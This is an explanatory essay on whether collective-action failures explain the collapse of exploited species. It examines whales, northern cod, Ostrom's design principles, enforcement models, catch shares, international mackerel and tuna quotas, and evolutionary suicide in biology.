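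Allen and Keay (2001), in *The First Great Whale Extinction*, argue that hunters had brought this population to the brink of extinction by 1828 because British whalers became much more productive after 1750. As in the example fishery, better skill and equipment can reduce a stock even if the price of the catch stays the same.

Allen and Keay (2004), in *Saving the Whales*, also applied what amounts to the single-owner test by asking whether a regulator who cared only about the profits of the early Dutch whaling industry would have kept the whales alive. Under the assumptions economists commonly make about fisheries, the regulator would have, and the whalers would have earned more. But they consider those assumptions implausible for this industry. Under more realistic ones, no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the whales.

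This seriously weakens the collective action explanation because, if Allen and Keay are right, whalers who cooperated perfectly to maximize profit would also have destroyed the population. The bowhead's slow breeding makes this plausible, for the same reason Clark thought exterminating the blue whale might be profitable. But Allen and Keay's conclusion depends on the model, as the contrast between their two sets of assumptions shows. It also covers only one population in one period, so it does not settle the matter for faster-growing whales or for later owners with cheaper credit.

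In the twentieth century, whalers with powered catcher boats and floating factories turned to the Antarctic. This time the governments of the whaling countries did agree on a limit. From the 1940s, their Antarctic factory fleets shared a yearly total, at first 16,000 "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The season closed when the fleets together reached the total.

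A shared limit of this kind rewards speed. Suppose two fleets are allowed to kill 1,000 whales between them, and each catches 10 a day. The season lasts 50 days and each fleet gets 500 whales. If one fleet doubles its boats, it catches 20 a day, the season ends after 33 days, and it gets about 667. The other fleet then has good reason to double its boats too. Once it does, each gets 500 again, but with twice as many boats and a season of 25 days.

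The race wasted money, but it did not increase the number of whales killed as long as the fleets obeyed the limit. The whales declined because the limit was too high, and owners who had paid for more boats had a strong reason to oppose a lower one. Counting in units also failed to protect the rarest species. A blue whale filled as much of the quota as two fin whales but took only one chase, so a gunner who met one would shoot it. Fin whales covered the cost of the voyage, so fleets could keep killing blue whales after blue whales alone had become too scarce to justify a voyage.

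Soviet fleets broke the rules on a huge scale. They killed more than 48,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere between the late 1940s and the early 1970s but reported fewer than 3,000. Russian biologists revealed the true figures in the 1990s. The fleets worked for the state rather than for private profit. Planners set production targets, crews earned bonuses for exceeding them, and a good catch could lead to a higher target the next year.

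The tragedy of the commons explains only part of the Soviet catch. Soviet fleets competed with those of other countries, which gave Moscow less reason to spare whales. But a manager whose pay depended on the year's output would have had the same reason to kill whales if no foreign ship had been in the Antarctic, and a state that owned every whale could have set the same targets. Because the Soviets killed whales secretly, scientists in other countries were working with false catch figures.

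Whaling clearly passes the cause test, and it remained profitable long enough to cause collapses. It is uncertain what the early bowhead hunters believed about the number of whales. The Antarctic whalers had fair warning, because by the early 1960s scientists advising the whaling countries had said that the quota was far too high.

### Northern cod

*Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) estimates that boats took 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of cod a year off Newfoundland and Labrador from the early sixteenth century to the 1950s. European trawlers then began to fish the offshore banks where the cod gather to spawn. The catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Twelve foreign countries took some 690,000 tonnes of it, according to *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* by Baird, Bishop and Murphy.

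This first crash fits the collective action explanation well. Any country could fish there, and the international commission for the area at first regulated little more than the mesh size of nets. It introduced catch limits in 1973 but set them too high for the fleets to reach. By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

In 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles from the coast, which put it in charge of most of the stock, and greatly reduced foreign fishing. The government adopted a cautious target of catching about 20 per cent of the fishable cod each year, and at first aimed lower so that the stock could rebuild. If open access had been the only problem, the cod should have recovered. They increased until about 1984 but had collapsed again by 1992, and Schijns and colleagues estimate that the stock fell below 1 per cent of its original size.

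The government's scientists had greatly overestimated the number of cod. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, concluded that the fishing rate since 1977 had been at least double the target. The fleets had been catching about a third of the larger cod every year while the government believed its cautious policy was working.

Baird and colleagues, who worked for the fisheries department, explain how this happened. The scientists estimated the size of the stock from the catch per hour of commercial trawlers, which more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, and from a yearly research survey, which always gave a lower estimate. They usually settled on a figure about midway between the two, although they had no good reason to trust them equally. Part of the rise in catch per hour came from crews getting better at finding fish.

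When fish crowd together, fishing stays profitable as the stock shrinks, and catch rates become especially misleading. Suppose a stock loses three quarters of its fish, but the survivors gather so closely that a boat's catch only halves. If better equipment then doubles the boat's catch, the catch returns to its original level, and a scientist who uses the catch rate to measure the stock will see no decline.

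The 1986 research survey also misled scientists, because it found many more cod than the surveys of the previous two years. They suspected that cold water had kept fish away from the earlier surveys, so they accepted the high number and in 1987 put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. They later cut the 1986 estimate to about 60 per cent of the original figure. The cod case therefore largely fails the knowledge test for the years before 1988.

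Inshore fishermen were increasingly sceptical of the official numbers, and Harris thinks the government might have taken this as a warning if it had been less committed to the belief that its plan was working. These fishermen depended on cod that migrated to the coast in summer, so they could notice a shortage while the trawlers offshore were still filling their nets.

Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the catches allowed after 1988. Baird and colleagues report that, given the corrected estimate, the government's own target implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989. The government allowed 235,000 tonnes, which was meant to hold the stock steady for a year. In early 1990 Harris urged cutting the fishing rate by about a third immediately and then further, but even he saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

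Political pressure probably influenced these decisions, since many coastal towns depended on cod. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, argue that bureaucratic and political influences interfered with the department's research and with what it told the public. A witness told the House of Commons of Canada that the director of a government laboratory had suppressed a 1986 analysis showing much heavier fishing than the official estimate. Chisholm, in *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, argues that weak science helped the government justify its policies. If the witness is right, the failure before 1988 was partly a refusal to learn, but honest scientists could have made most of the errors that Baird and colleagues describe.

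Researchers still disagree about how much of the collapse was due to fishing. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), deaths from causes other than fishing rose sharply in the early 1990s, to a rate that would kill more than nine in ten of the larger cod within a year. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. The stock kept shrinking until 1995, three years after the main fishery closed, which is hard to explain by fishing alone.

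Schijns and colleagues reply that the cod had lived through similar cold from the 1850s to the 1930s without visibly affecting catches. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman compared 20 cod stocks and found very heavy fishing in the years before they collapsed. In *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse of northern cod?*, Myers and Cadigan (1994) questioned the statistical evidence for a rise in natural deaths. Earlier analysts had assumed that a survey's errors for fish of different ages were unrelated, but a survey in a bad year may miss fish of every age at once.

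Crews may also have thrown overboard some of the fish that appear to have died naturally. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, found that young cod died at higher rates where fishing for adults was heavier, as one would expect if boats were discarding small fish. Most likely, overfishing left the stock small and vulnerable, and cold water and hunger then made the collapse much deeper. Harvesting passes the cause test for the decline, but its share of the final crash is uncertain.

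Discarding also shows how rivalry can continue under a single government. A crew that throws back small cod has more room for large ones, which sell for more, and it shares the loss of future fish with every other crew. If it does not report the discards, it also distorts the figures that scientists use to estimate the stock. Canada's control was also incomplete because foreign boats could still fish the parts of the Grand Bank beyond the 200-mile limit. Canada was therefore not the single owner described in the test, and its failure does not show what such an owner would have done.

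An owner with an accurate count would probably have kept plenty of cod. Schijns and colleagues estimate an intrinsic growth rate of 25 per cent a year and a natural stock of about 6 million tonnes. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, an owner would have kept at least 1.8 million tonnes. Both estimates are uncertain, and *Comment on 'Five centuries of cod catches in eastern Canada'* (Holm, Hayes and Nicholls, 2022) argues that early catches were much higher than Schijns and colleagues assumed. But even with an intrinsic growth rate of 14 per cent, the bottom of the estimated range, the cod would have been worth keeping. Canada instead encouraged many people to fish harder by subsidising new trawlers after 1977.

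The government closed the main fishery, so nobody can say whether boats would have hunted the last cod at a profit. Small inshore fisheries continued in most years, and the commercial fishery reopened in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada now estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 70 per cent chance that it is in the "Healthy Zone". Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* argues that this label results largely from lower benchmarks. The department admits that its revisions have improved the stock's apparent status more than the change in the amount of fish justifies. More than thirty years after the collapse, it is still difficult to determine how many cod there are and how many there should be.

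The table gives the verdicts. "Pass" means that the evidence supports the collective action explanation on that test.

| Case and outcome | Cause | Incentive | Single owner | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger pigeon: extinct | Probable pass | Probable pass, down to a breeding threshold | Unknown | Mixed |
| Plains bison: collapsed | Pass | Pass, down to a remnant | Probable pass | Pass |
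| Whales: collapsed | Pass | Pass for the collapses, except that targets drove Soviet whaling | Probable fail for the eastern Arctic bowhead, unknown for Antarctic whales | Unknown for the bowhead, pass for Antarctic whales |
| Northern cod: collapsed | Pass for the decline, disputed for the final crash | Unknown below the level at which the fishery closed | Probable pass, given an accurate count | Largely fail until 1988, pass afterwards |

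## When users of a shared stock limit their catch

Some groups have shared pastures, fishing grounds and irrigation water for centuries without ruining them. Rivalry is a more convincing explanation of an extinction if the harvesters lacked the conditions that made this restraint possible.

### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), compared long-lasting arrangements for sharing a resource with others that had broken down. The rules differed greatly from place to place, but she found eight features that most of the successful arrangements had in common. She called them design principles:

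1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group that may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members who take more also contribute more.
3. Most people who have to obey the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who watch for cheating are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
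7. The government lets the group make its own rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, local groups are part of larger organizations that manage the whole.

Monitoring matters because a fine works only if cheats expect to pay it. In the earlier example, any fine above 0.85 stops a herder from adding an animal if the others always catch him. If they catch him one time in five, the fine must exceed 4.25. Yet many of the successful groups Ostrom studied fined first offenders very little. She thought a small fine also reassured the person who paid it, since it showed that other cheats were probably getting caught too.

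One of the successful cases Elinor Ostrom described was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. The villagers owned their summer pastures in common. A rule of 1517, much like the grazing rules that Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop describe, forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by comparing a man's cows with his hay. The official who fined offenders kept half the money, so he had a reason to look for them.

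Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, was one of her cases of failure. Its fishermen worked long nets from the beach and took turns at the best places. The turns were fair, but nobody effectively limited the number of nets. Officials failed to enforce the national rules that restricted new ones. Suppose 50 nets share 100 good fishing days, two days each. A 51st net gets 1.96 days, taken from the other 50, and the village has paid for another net without catching more fish. The extra nets mainly reduced the fishermen's income and put the fish in little danger.

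Ostrom drew her principles from the cases she had read, so they needed testing on others. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found that the evidence largely supported them. It recommended splitting three of the eight principles in two, which makes eleven. *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo, 2011) compared 130 fisheries that fishers and governments managed together. Strong local leadership, which is not on Ostrom's list, was the best predictor of success. Such studies can't easily separate cause from effect, because people may find it easier to lead, and to follow rules, when fish are plentiful.

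A more serious criticism is that Ostrom's cases are small. She limited her study to resources within one country, with between 50 and 15,000 users. In *Ostrom, Hardin and the commons*, Araral (2014) argues that Ostrom was right about small local commons but that Hardin was right about many national and global ones. Many of her cases also concerned water, grass or timber, which a group can overuse without exterminating a species.

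Still, the principles are useful for judging cases of extinction and collapse. The passenger pigeon trade met almost none of them, since the hunters were often strangers who followed the flocks across much of a continent and ignored Pennsylvania's ban on killing nesting birds. If the trade had depended on one colony that returned to the same wood each year, and the hunters had all lived nearby, their failure to limit the catch would be harder to explain.

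### How much enforcement is enough

Ostrom's list does not specify how often a group must catch cheats. Copeland and Taylor (2009), in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, work this out for a government that limits how much time each user spends harvesting. The government can't watch everyone, and its harshest penalty is taking away a cheat's right to harvest, so users obey only if that right is worth keeping.

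Suppose that 4,000 licensed owners in the example fishery have one boat each. If 2,000 boats fished full time, they would eventually empty the sea, so the government lets each owner fish for only a share *x* of the year. If a full year's fishing earns a profit of *e*, an honest owner earns *xe* a year and a cheat who fishes all year earns *e*. Suppose also that an owner has a 10 per cent chance each year of dying or retiring, but otherwise values later income as much as present income. An honest owner's licence is then worth ten years' profit, or 10*xe*.

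If the government catches cheats at a rate of *m* a year, cheating costs an owner 10*mxe* a year on average and gains him (1 − *x*)*e*. He obeys if the cost is at least as large as the gain, which means

*x* ≥ 1/(1 + 10*m*).

The condition does not depend on the profit *e*, because a higher profit makes cheating more tempting but makes the licence more valuable in the same proportion. The condition also shows that a limit can be too strict to enforce. If the government catches a cheat once in ten years, owners will obey a rule that lets them fish half the year, but not one that lets them fish only a quarter of it, because honest fishing would then earn so little that they would risk losing the licence.

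| A cheat is caught, on average | Smallest fleet the government can enforce, in full-time boats | Fish in the sea | Yearly profit | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 10 years | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0 | Hardin |
| Once in 5 years | 1,333 | 33,300 | 1.8 million | Ostrom |
| Once in 2 years | 667 | 60,000 | 3.2 million | Clark |

Copeland and Taylor name the three types after Hardin, Ostrom and Colin Clark. In a Hardin economy, even the strictest limit that owners would obey allows enough fishing to destroy the stock. Profits disappear long before fishing reaches that level, so licences become worthless and the fishery settles at the open-access equilibrium. In an Ostrom economy, the government can protect some of the profit but never reach the best result. In a Clark economy, when the price is high enough, it can hold the fleet to its most profitable size, which is 800 boats in this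 example.

A high price can therefore improve management, although it makes open access more destructive. If the fish in the Ostrom row sold for 500 instead of 1,000, boats would lose money at any stock below 40,000. The strictest enforceable limit would let the stock fall to 33,300, so a licence would be worth nothing and the fishery would in practice be open to all. Once the price passes 600, honest fishing is profitable at 33,300 fish, so owners have a profit to lose. The stock then stays at that level at any higher price, whereas under open access a price of 10,000 would leave only 2,000 fish. Copeland and Taylor conclude that opening a country to trade, which often raises the price of its fish or timber, can ruin a resource in a Hardin economy but lead to better rules in the other two.

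Slow-breeding animals need far more enforcement. If the fish could grow by only 5 per cent a year instead of 20, 500 boats could wipe them out. A government that caught cheats once in two years could not keep the fleet below 667 boats, so the fishery would be a Hardin economy, although the same enforcement made the faster-growing fishery a Clark economy. More licence holders or better equipment would have a similar effect. A government that discounts the future heavily may not want to save such a stock at all, for the same reason that Clark's single owner might not.

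Copeland and Taylor admit that their model is highly stylized and "fits no resource industry exactly". Its users never watch or punish one another, which is odd because one of the model's types is named after Ostrom, who documented users doing both. A government that could also confiscate a cheat's boat could enforce stricter limits. The model also requires a government with authority over all the users, and no government had that authority over the whalers of the high seas.

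### Experiments with a resource that players can destroy

Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, put people in groups of eight and let them divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The more a group put into the resource, the more likely the resource was to be destroyed, which ended the game. A resource with a 10 per cent chance of destruction in each round would have only a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty rounds. In one version, there was no risk as long as the group's total stayed below a certain level. The groups usually destroyed the resource quickly, even in this version.

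These players could not talk to one another. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested the effect of talking in a similar game, where the resource could lose its value but not disappear. When players had many tokens and could not talk, groups earned about a fifth of the greatest possible profit from the resource. Groups that could talk between rounds earned nearly three quarters of it, and groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned about nine tenths. The players who talked could break their promises and earn more by doing so. Many people evidently keep a promise even when it costs them money, so small groups fail less often than the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

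Knowing that a stock could suddenly collapse may also help users limit their catch. Lindahl, Crépin and Schill (2016), in *Potential Disasters can Turn the Tragedy into Success*, gave small groups of students a shared stock and let them talk. For some groups, the stock's growth dropped sharply if the stock fell below a threshold. These groups managed their stock more efficiently than groups without a threshold, apparently because the danger gave them a reason to discuss the problem properly and commit to a plan. Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015), in *Collective action and the risk of ecosystem regime shifts*, told groups that a threshold might exist. Players were more willing to cooperate when the threshold was certain or very likely.

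Students playing for small sums may behave differently from people who fish for a living, but 256 Colombian fishers who played a similar game in groups of four also took fewer fish when there was a threshold (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020, *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*). This suggests that an Allee effect, which makes a species easier to exterminate, could also encourage hunters to spare it if they know about the threshold and can talk to each other, but pigeon hunters who saw millions of birds in one place had no warning of a threshold.

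A few people can exhaust a shared stock even when most users limit their catch. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues let each member of a five-person group take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise later groups got nothing. Most players took a fair share, but the first groups still exhausted most of the pools. For example, if four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool does not refill.

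Voting solved the problem when all five players had to take the median of their votes. It generally failed when the vote bound only three of them. If those three take 10 each and the other two take 20 each, the total is 70. An agreement among most users of a wild stock has the same weakness.

### Catch shares

Many governments now divide a fishery's yearly limit into catch shares, which each entitle a fisher or group to a fixed part of the limit. Shareholders then have no reason to race each other for fish. In the earlier whaling example, a fleet that doubled its boats could take whales from its rival's half of the quota. If each fleet had instead had the right to catch 500 of the 1,000 whales, the extra boats would not have increased its catch. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) found in *Catch shares slow the race to fish* that fishing seasons in the United States became longer after fisheries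 adopted shares.

The best-known evidence that catch shares also protect fish comes from *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* by Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008). They used records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10 per cent of its recorded maximum. By 2003, 27 per cent of the fisheries without shares had collapsed, and those with shares were about half as likely to have collapsed. They estimated that if every fishery had adopted shares from 1970, only 9 per cent would have collapsed.

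But governments did not choose these 121 fisheries at random, and may have introduced shares where fishers were already well organized or the stock was in good condition. Costello and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by comparing similar fisheries and by comparing fisheries with their own earlier records, but these comparisons can't remove them all. A fall in catch is also a poor measure of collapse, because the catch drops when a government cuts the quota to protect the fish. Chu (2009), in *Thirty years later*, looked at the quantity of fish in 20 stocks and found that it improved in 12 after governments introduced shares but continued to decline in 8.

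The limit on the total catch may matter more than how governments divide it. Someone who owns 1 per cent of the quota gets only about 1 per cent of the benefit from a fish he spares, so he still has a reason to exceed his share if nobody is checking. *Can catch shares fisheries better track management targets?* (Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues, 2012) compared 345 stocks. Fishing was too heavy in 41 per cent of those where governments limited only boats or days at sea, 13 per cent of those with a limit on the total catch, and 9 per cent of those with catch shares. The study found no evidence that either kind of quota had increased the quantity of fish. Shares probably raise fishers' incomes and may make strict limits easier to accept, but the evidence that they prevent collapse is weaker than the figures from 2008 suggest.

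Figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) show that restraint is uneven. Its *Review of the state of world marine fishery resources* (2025) assessed 2,570 stocks and classed 35.5 per cent as overfished, compared with about 10 per cent in 1974. Large stocks are in better condition than small ones, since 77 per cent of the fish landed came from stocks that were not overfished. In the north-east Pacific, where the United States and Canada control most of the fishing, 93 per cent of stocks were at sustainable levels, compared with 35 per cent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, which more than twenty countries share. "Overfished" here means too small to supply the largest sustainable catch, so the figures do not show how many stocks are near extinction.

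### North-east Atlantic mackerel

When several states share a stock, no higher government can enforce a limit on their catch. Six coastal parties share the mackerel of the north-east Atlantic: the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russian boats also fish them, mostly in international waters. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises them each year on how much they can catch.

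The group of users changed when mackerel spread into northern waters. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,000 in 2008, and the Faroese catch from 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011. The countries that already fished for mackerel would have had to accept smaller shares to make room, and the parties could not agree on how much smaller. Each has since set its own quota.

| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Sum of the quotas | Catch |
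| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 527,000–572,000 | 885,000 | 877,000 |
| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,402,000 |
| 2018 | 551,000 | 998,000 | 1,024,000 |
| 2021 | 852,000 | 1,199,000 | 1,083,000 |
| 2024 | 739,000 | 991,000 | 898,000 |

These figures come from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), which put the average overshoot since 2010 at 39 per cent. By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to 2.7 million tonnes, less than the 3.1 million below which ICES considers reproduction at risk.

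The parties have argued more about how to divide the catch than about whether to limit it. Norway had 22.5 per cent under a 2014 arrangement but took 35 per cent of the agreed total in 2021, as the European Commission (2021) complained in a letter to the Norwegian government. Ireland's fisheries minister called the quotas of Norway, Iceland and the Faroes "inflated and unjustified" in the Irish Government's *McConalogue demands strong EU action on mackerel quotas*. A country that cuts its quota alone leaves most of the benefit to the others, and may fear that a smaller quota will weaken its claim in the next negotiation.

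For 2026 ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes, 70 per cent less than its advice for 2025. The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025) reports that the EU proposed adopting this figure, but most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, opposed it. In December the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes made their own agreement. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives their limit for the whole stock as 299,010 tonnes, of which they allocated themselves 79.45 per cent. The EU fishing industry objected that this left too little for the EU, according to World Fishing.

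The European Commission protested that the limit was 72 per cent above the scientific advice and that it threatened "irreversible damage", according to AFP's *EU protests UK-Norway deal allowing mackerel overfishing* (2025). ICES's forecasts suggest that the higher limit added less risk than this implies. It estimated a 39 per cent chance that the stock would still be below the danger line in 2027 if boats caught nothing, 50 per cent if they caught the advised amount, and 57 per cent if they caught the agreed 299,010 tonnes. A larger danger was that the catch would exceed even the higher limit, because the agreement did not bind everyone fishing the stock.

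The EU then adopted the higher limit too. The European Commission (2026) explained in a letter that May that it did not want to put EU fishers at a disadvantage. This is how Hardin expected restrained users to behave once they saw others gaining at their expense. The six coastal parties' quotas still added up to about 323,000 tonnes, or about 108 per cent of the limit, because the EU and Greenland claimed more than the other four had left them. Russia set itself another 67,548 tonnes, which brought the total to about 390,000 tonnes, more than twice what scientists had advised.

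In June 2026 the NEAFC members other than Russia agreed to restrict Russian fishing. *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (Perishable News, 2026), a Commission statement, describes a cap of 1,495 tonnes on Russia's catch in international waters, and a ban on refuelling Russian vessels that exceed it or taking fish from them. The EU, the UK and Iceland also decided to close their ports to vessels carrying more than the cap. The measures were due to take effect on 28 August, despite Russia's objection. They create a penalty, which earlier arrangements lacked, but it applies only to an outsider. Even if Russia had caught nothing all year, the coastal parties' own quotas would have been 85 per cent above the advice.

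On 30 September ICES raised its mackerel catch advice for 2027 to just under 352,000 tonnes (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). This is double the previous advice but 11 per cent below the roughly 400,000 tonnes expected to be caught in 2026 (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch*). The spawning stock had risen to 3.2 million tonnes. Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improvement vindicated the 2026 limit (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*).

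He has a point, because the countries cut their catch by nearly half from the 755,000 tonnes that ICES expected for 2025. But one better assessment is weak evidence that the higher limit was safe. ICES had warned that its forecast depended heavily on assumptions about the number of young fish, so the countries may have been lucky. The parties scheduled another round of talks for 17 and 18 September, according to the Council of the European Union's *Coastal States consultations on a sharing arrangement for mackerel* (2026). At the start of October, Gatt was still calling for an agreement among all the coastal states.

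The mackerel dispute passes the knowledge test because every government receives the scientific advice. It also shows that a failure to cooperate can last for more than fifteen years without causing an extinction. The states overfished a valuable stock and then partly cut back, and billions of mackerel remain.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

States have done better with Atlantic bluefin tuna, which was in more danger because its range shrinks faster than its numbers. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets the catch limits. In 2007 the limit for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean was 29,500 tonnes, about twice what ICCAT's scientists advised. The scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000 tonnes there that year, roughly twice the limit.

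ICCAT cut the catch limit for eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna to 12,900 tonnes by 2011 and enforced it much better, with observers on board, shorter seasons and documents that tracked each fish to market. As the stock grew, ICCAT raised the limit again, to 40,570 tonnes for 2023. In 2021 the IUCN moved the species from "Endangered" to "Least Concern", although the smaller western stock had recovered much less. Both lower catches and a run of good breeding years in the early 2000s contributed to the recovery.

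The bluefin countries had two advantages over the mackerel countries. They had already agreed on national shares, so they could cut every quota without a new argument over how to divide the catch. They also faced a credible threat from outside. In 2010 Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in bluefin, which would have closed Japan, the most important market, to their fishers. Governments voted it down, but the possibility of another attempt probably made strict limits more attractive to the industry.

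The same commission has failed with another tuna, the yellowfin. Bylett (2026) reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* that in November 2026 its members again could not agree on how to divide the catch, after exceeding the limit for 12 years. An international organization is therefore not enough to keep the catch within the limit if its members have not settled their shares.

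### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission went beyond quotas in 1982, when its members voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Most of the countries that voted for this moratorium no longer hunted whales commercially, or never had, so they lost nothing by giving up whaling. Many of their citizens also wanted the whales alive.

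The whaling countries had not agreed among themselves to stop. Any member that objected in time was exempt, and Norway used its objection to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, but it kept hunting under research permits, and in 2019 it left the commission to whale commercially in its own waters. Even so, whalers killed far fewer whales than before. Outsiders who valued the whales had found a way to influence the hunters, which the people who valued the bird on the hillside could not do.

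The moratorium came too late to save the largest Antarctic whales from collapse. The commission had already banned the hunting of humpbacks there in 1963 and of blue whales soon afterwards, though Soviet fleets kept killing them illegally. *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation* (Zerbini and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the humpback population of the western South Atlantic has grown from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000, or 93 per cent of its original size. Antarctic blue whales have recovered far more slowly. In the late 1990s, after three decades of legal protection, their population was still around 1 per cent of its original size.

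## Can natural selection drive a species to extinction?

Natural selection can in theory drive a species to extinction, and in the laboratory cheating strains have wiped out whole populations of bacteria. Nobody has shown that this has happened to a wild species. The idea goes back at least to the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1939 that "it does not pay a species to be too well adapted". *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* (Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, 2007) quotes his example of a species so efficient that it destroys its food and starves.

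Each herder on Hardin's pasture works out what he would gain from another animal, but natural selection can create the same problem in plants, animals and bacteria without any calculation. A heritable trait spreads if its bearers leave more offspring than their neighbours, whatever its effect on population size. Fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an individual leaves, takes the place of rational interest. As on the pasture, the individual gets the whole benefit but shares the harm with everyone else.

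Trees are a familiar example. A forest receives the same sunlight whether its trees are short or tall, but a tree that outgrows its neighbours takes some of their light. Selection therefore favours height, even though trunks use material that could have gone into seeds, so a tall forest produces fewer seeds than a short one would. The loss comes from the material used to compete. If one tree took its neighbour's light and made as many seeds as the two would have made together, the forest would still produce the same number of seeds.

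Most of the earlier tests still apply. The cause test is whether the evolved trait killed the population, and the incentive test is whether the trait kept giving its carriers more offspring as the population shrank. The single-owner test becomes whether a population of genetically identical individuals, which have no evolutionary rivals among themselves, would have survived. The knowledge test does not apply, since a tree cannot foresee anything.

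### Component and collapsing tragedies

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) distinguishes two degrees of harm. In a component tragedy, competition lowers the group's average fitness but the group survives, as in a forest where trees compete for light by growing tall. In a collapsing tragedy, the shared resource disappears, and the group may die out if it needed that resource.

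Conflict within a bee colony can weaken or destroy it. In *Melipona* bees, more larvae develop into queens than the colony needs, which leaves it short of workers but still functioning. In the Cape honey bee, workers may stop helping and lay their own eggs instead. So few bees then do any work that the colony collapses, although the species survives.

The model by Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues shows what separates the two outcomes. Suppose an animal spends a share *z* of its energy on fighting for breeding sites, and the population average is *Z*. In a simple version of the model, the number of offspring it leaves is proportional to

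(*z*/*Z*)^*a* × (1 − *cz*) × (1 − *Z*).

The first factor is the advantage of fighting more than the others, and *a* measures the size of that advantage. The second is the harm to the fighter itself, for example from injuries. The third is what the whole population has left for breeding.

If *c* is zero, an animal always gains by fighting more than average, however much the others fight. Selection pushes *Z* towards 1, where no animal has energy left to breed, so the result is a collapsing tragedy. If *c* is 1, selection stops when *Z* reaches *a*/(1 + *a*), and the result is a component tragedy. The animals end up spending 9 per cent of their energy on fighting if *a* is 0.1, and half if *a* is 1. A population is therefore much safer if extreme selfishness also hurts the selfish individual, as it usually does when animals fight.

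### Evolving past a threshold

Evolutionary suicide occurs when natural selection within a population favours a trait that drives the population extinct. In many models, the population stays fairly large as the trait spreads, then collapses when it crosses a threshold beyond which no population size is stable.

The species described earlier dies out from any starting size if hunters take more than 16 per cent of it each year. The deaths could instead come from males fighting over females. Each new mutation makes its bearers slightly more aggressive and wins them more mates, so it spreads and raises the yearly death rate by one percentage point. At 16 per cent, the population still settles at 60,000. The next mutation spreads for the same reason, raising the rate to 17 per cent, and the population dies out.

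In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, Parvinen and Brännström (2016) found two ways that natural selection can drive a species to extinction in a model of animals that search for breeding sites. In one version, animals can breed only where two or three share a site. For example, if two animals share a site, each might have 6 offspring, but if three share it, each might have only 2. A third animal that settles there would then cut the site's total from 12 to 6. It would still have 2 offspring of its own, whereas if it kept looking, it may run out of time and have none. Selection can therefore favour settling until crowded sites are so common that the population cannot replace itself at any size.

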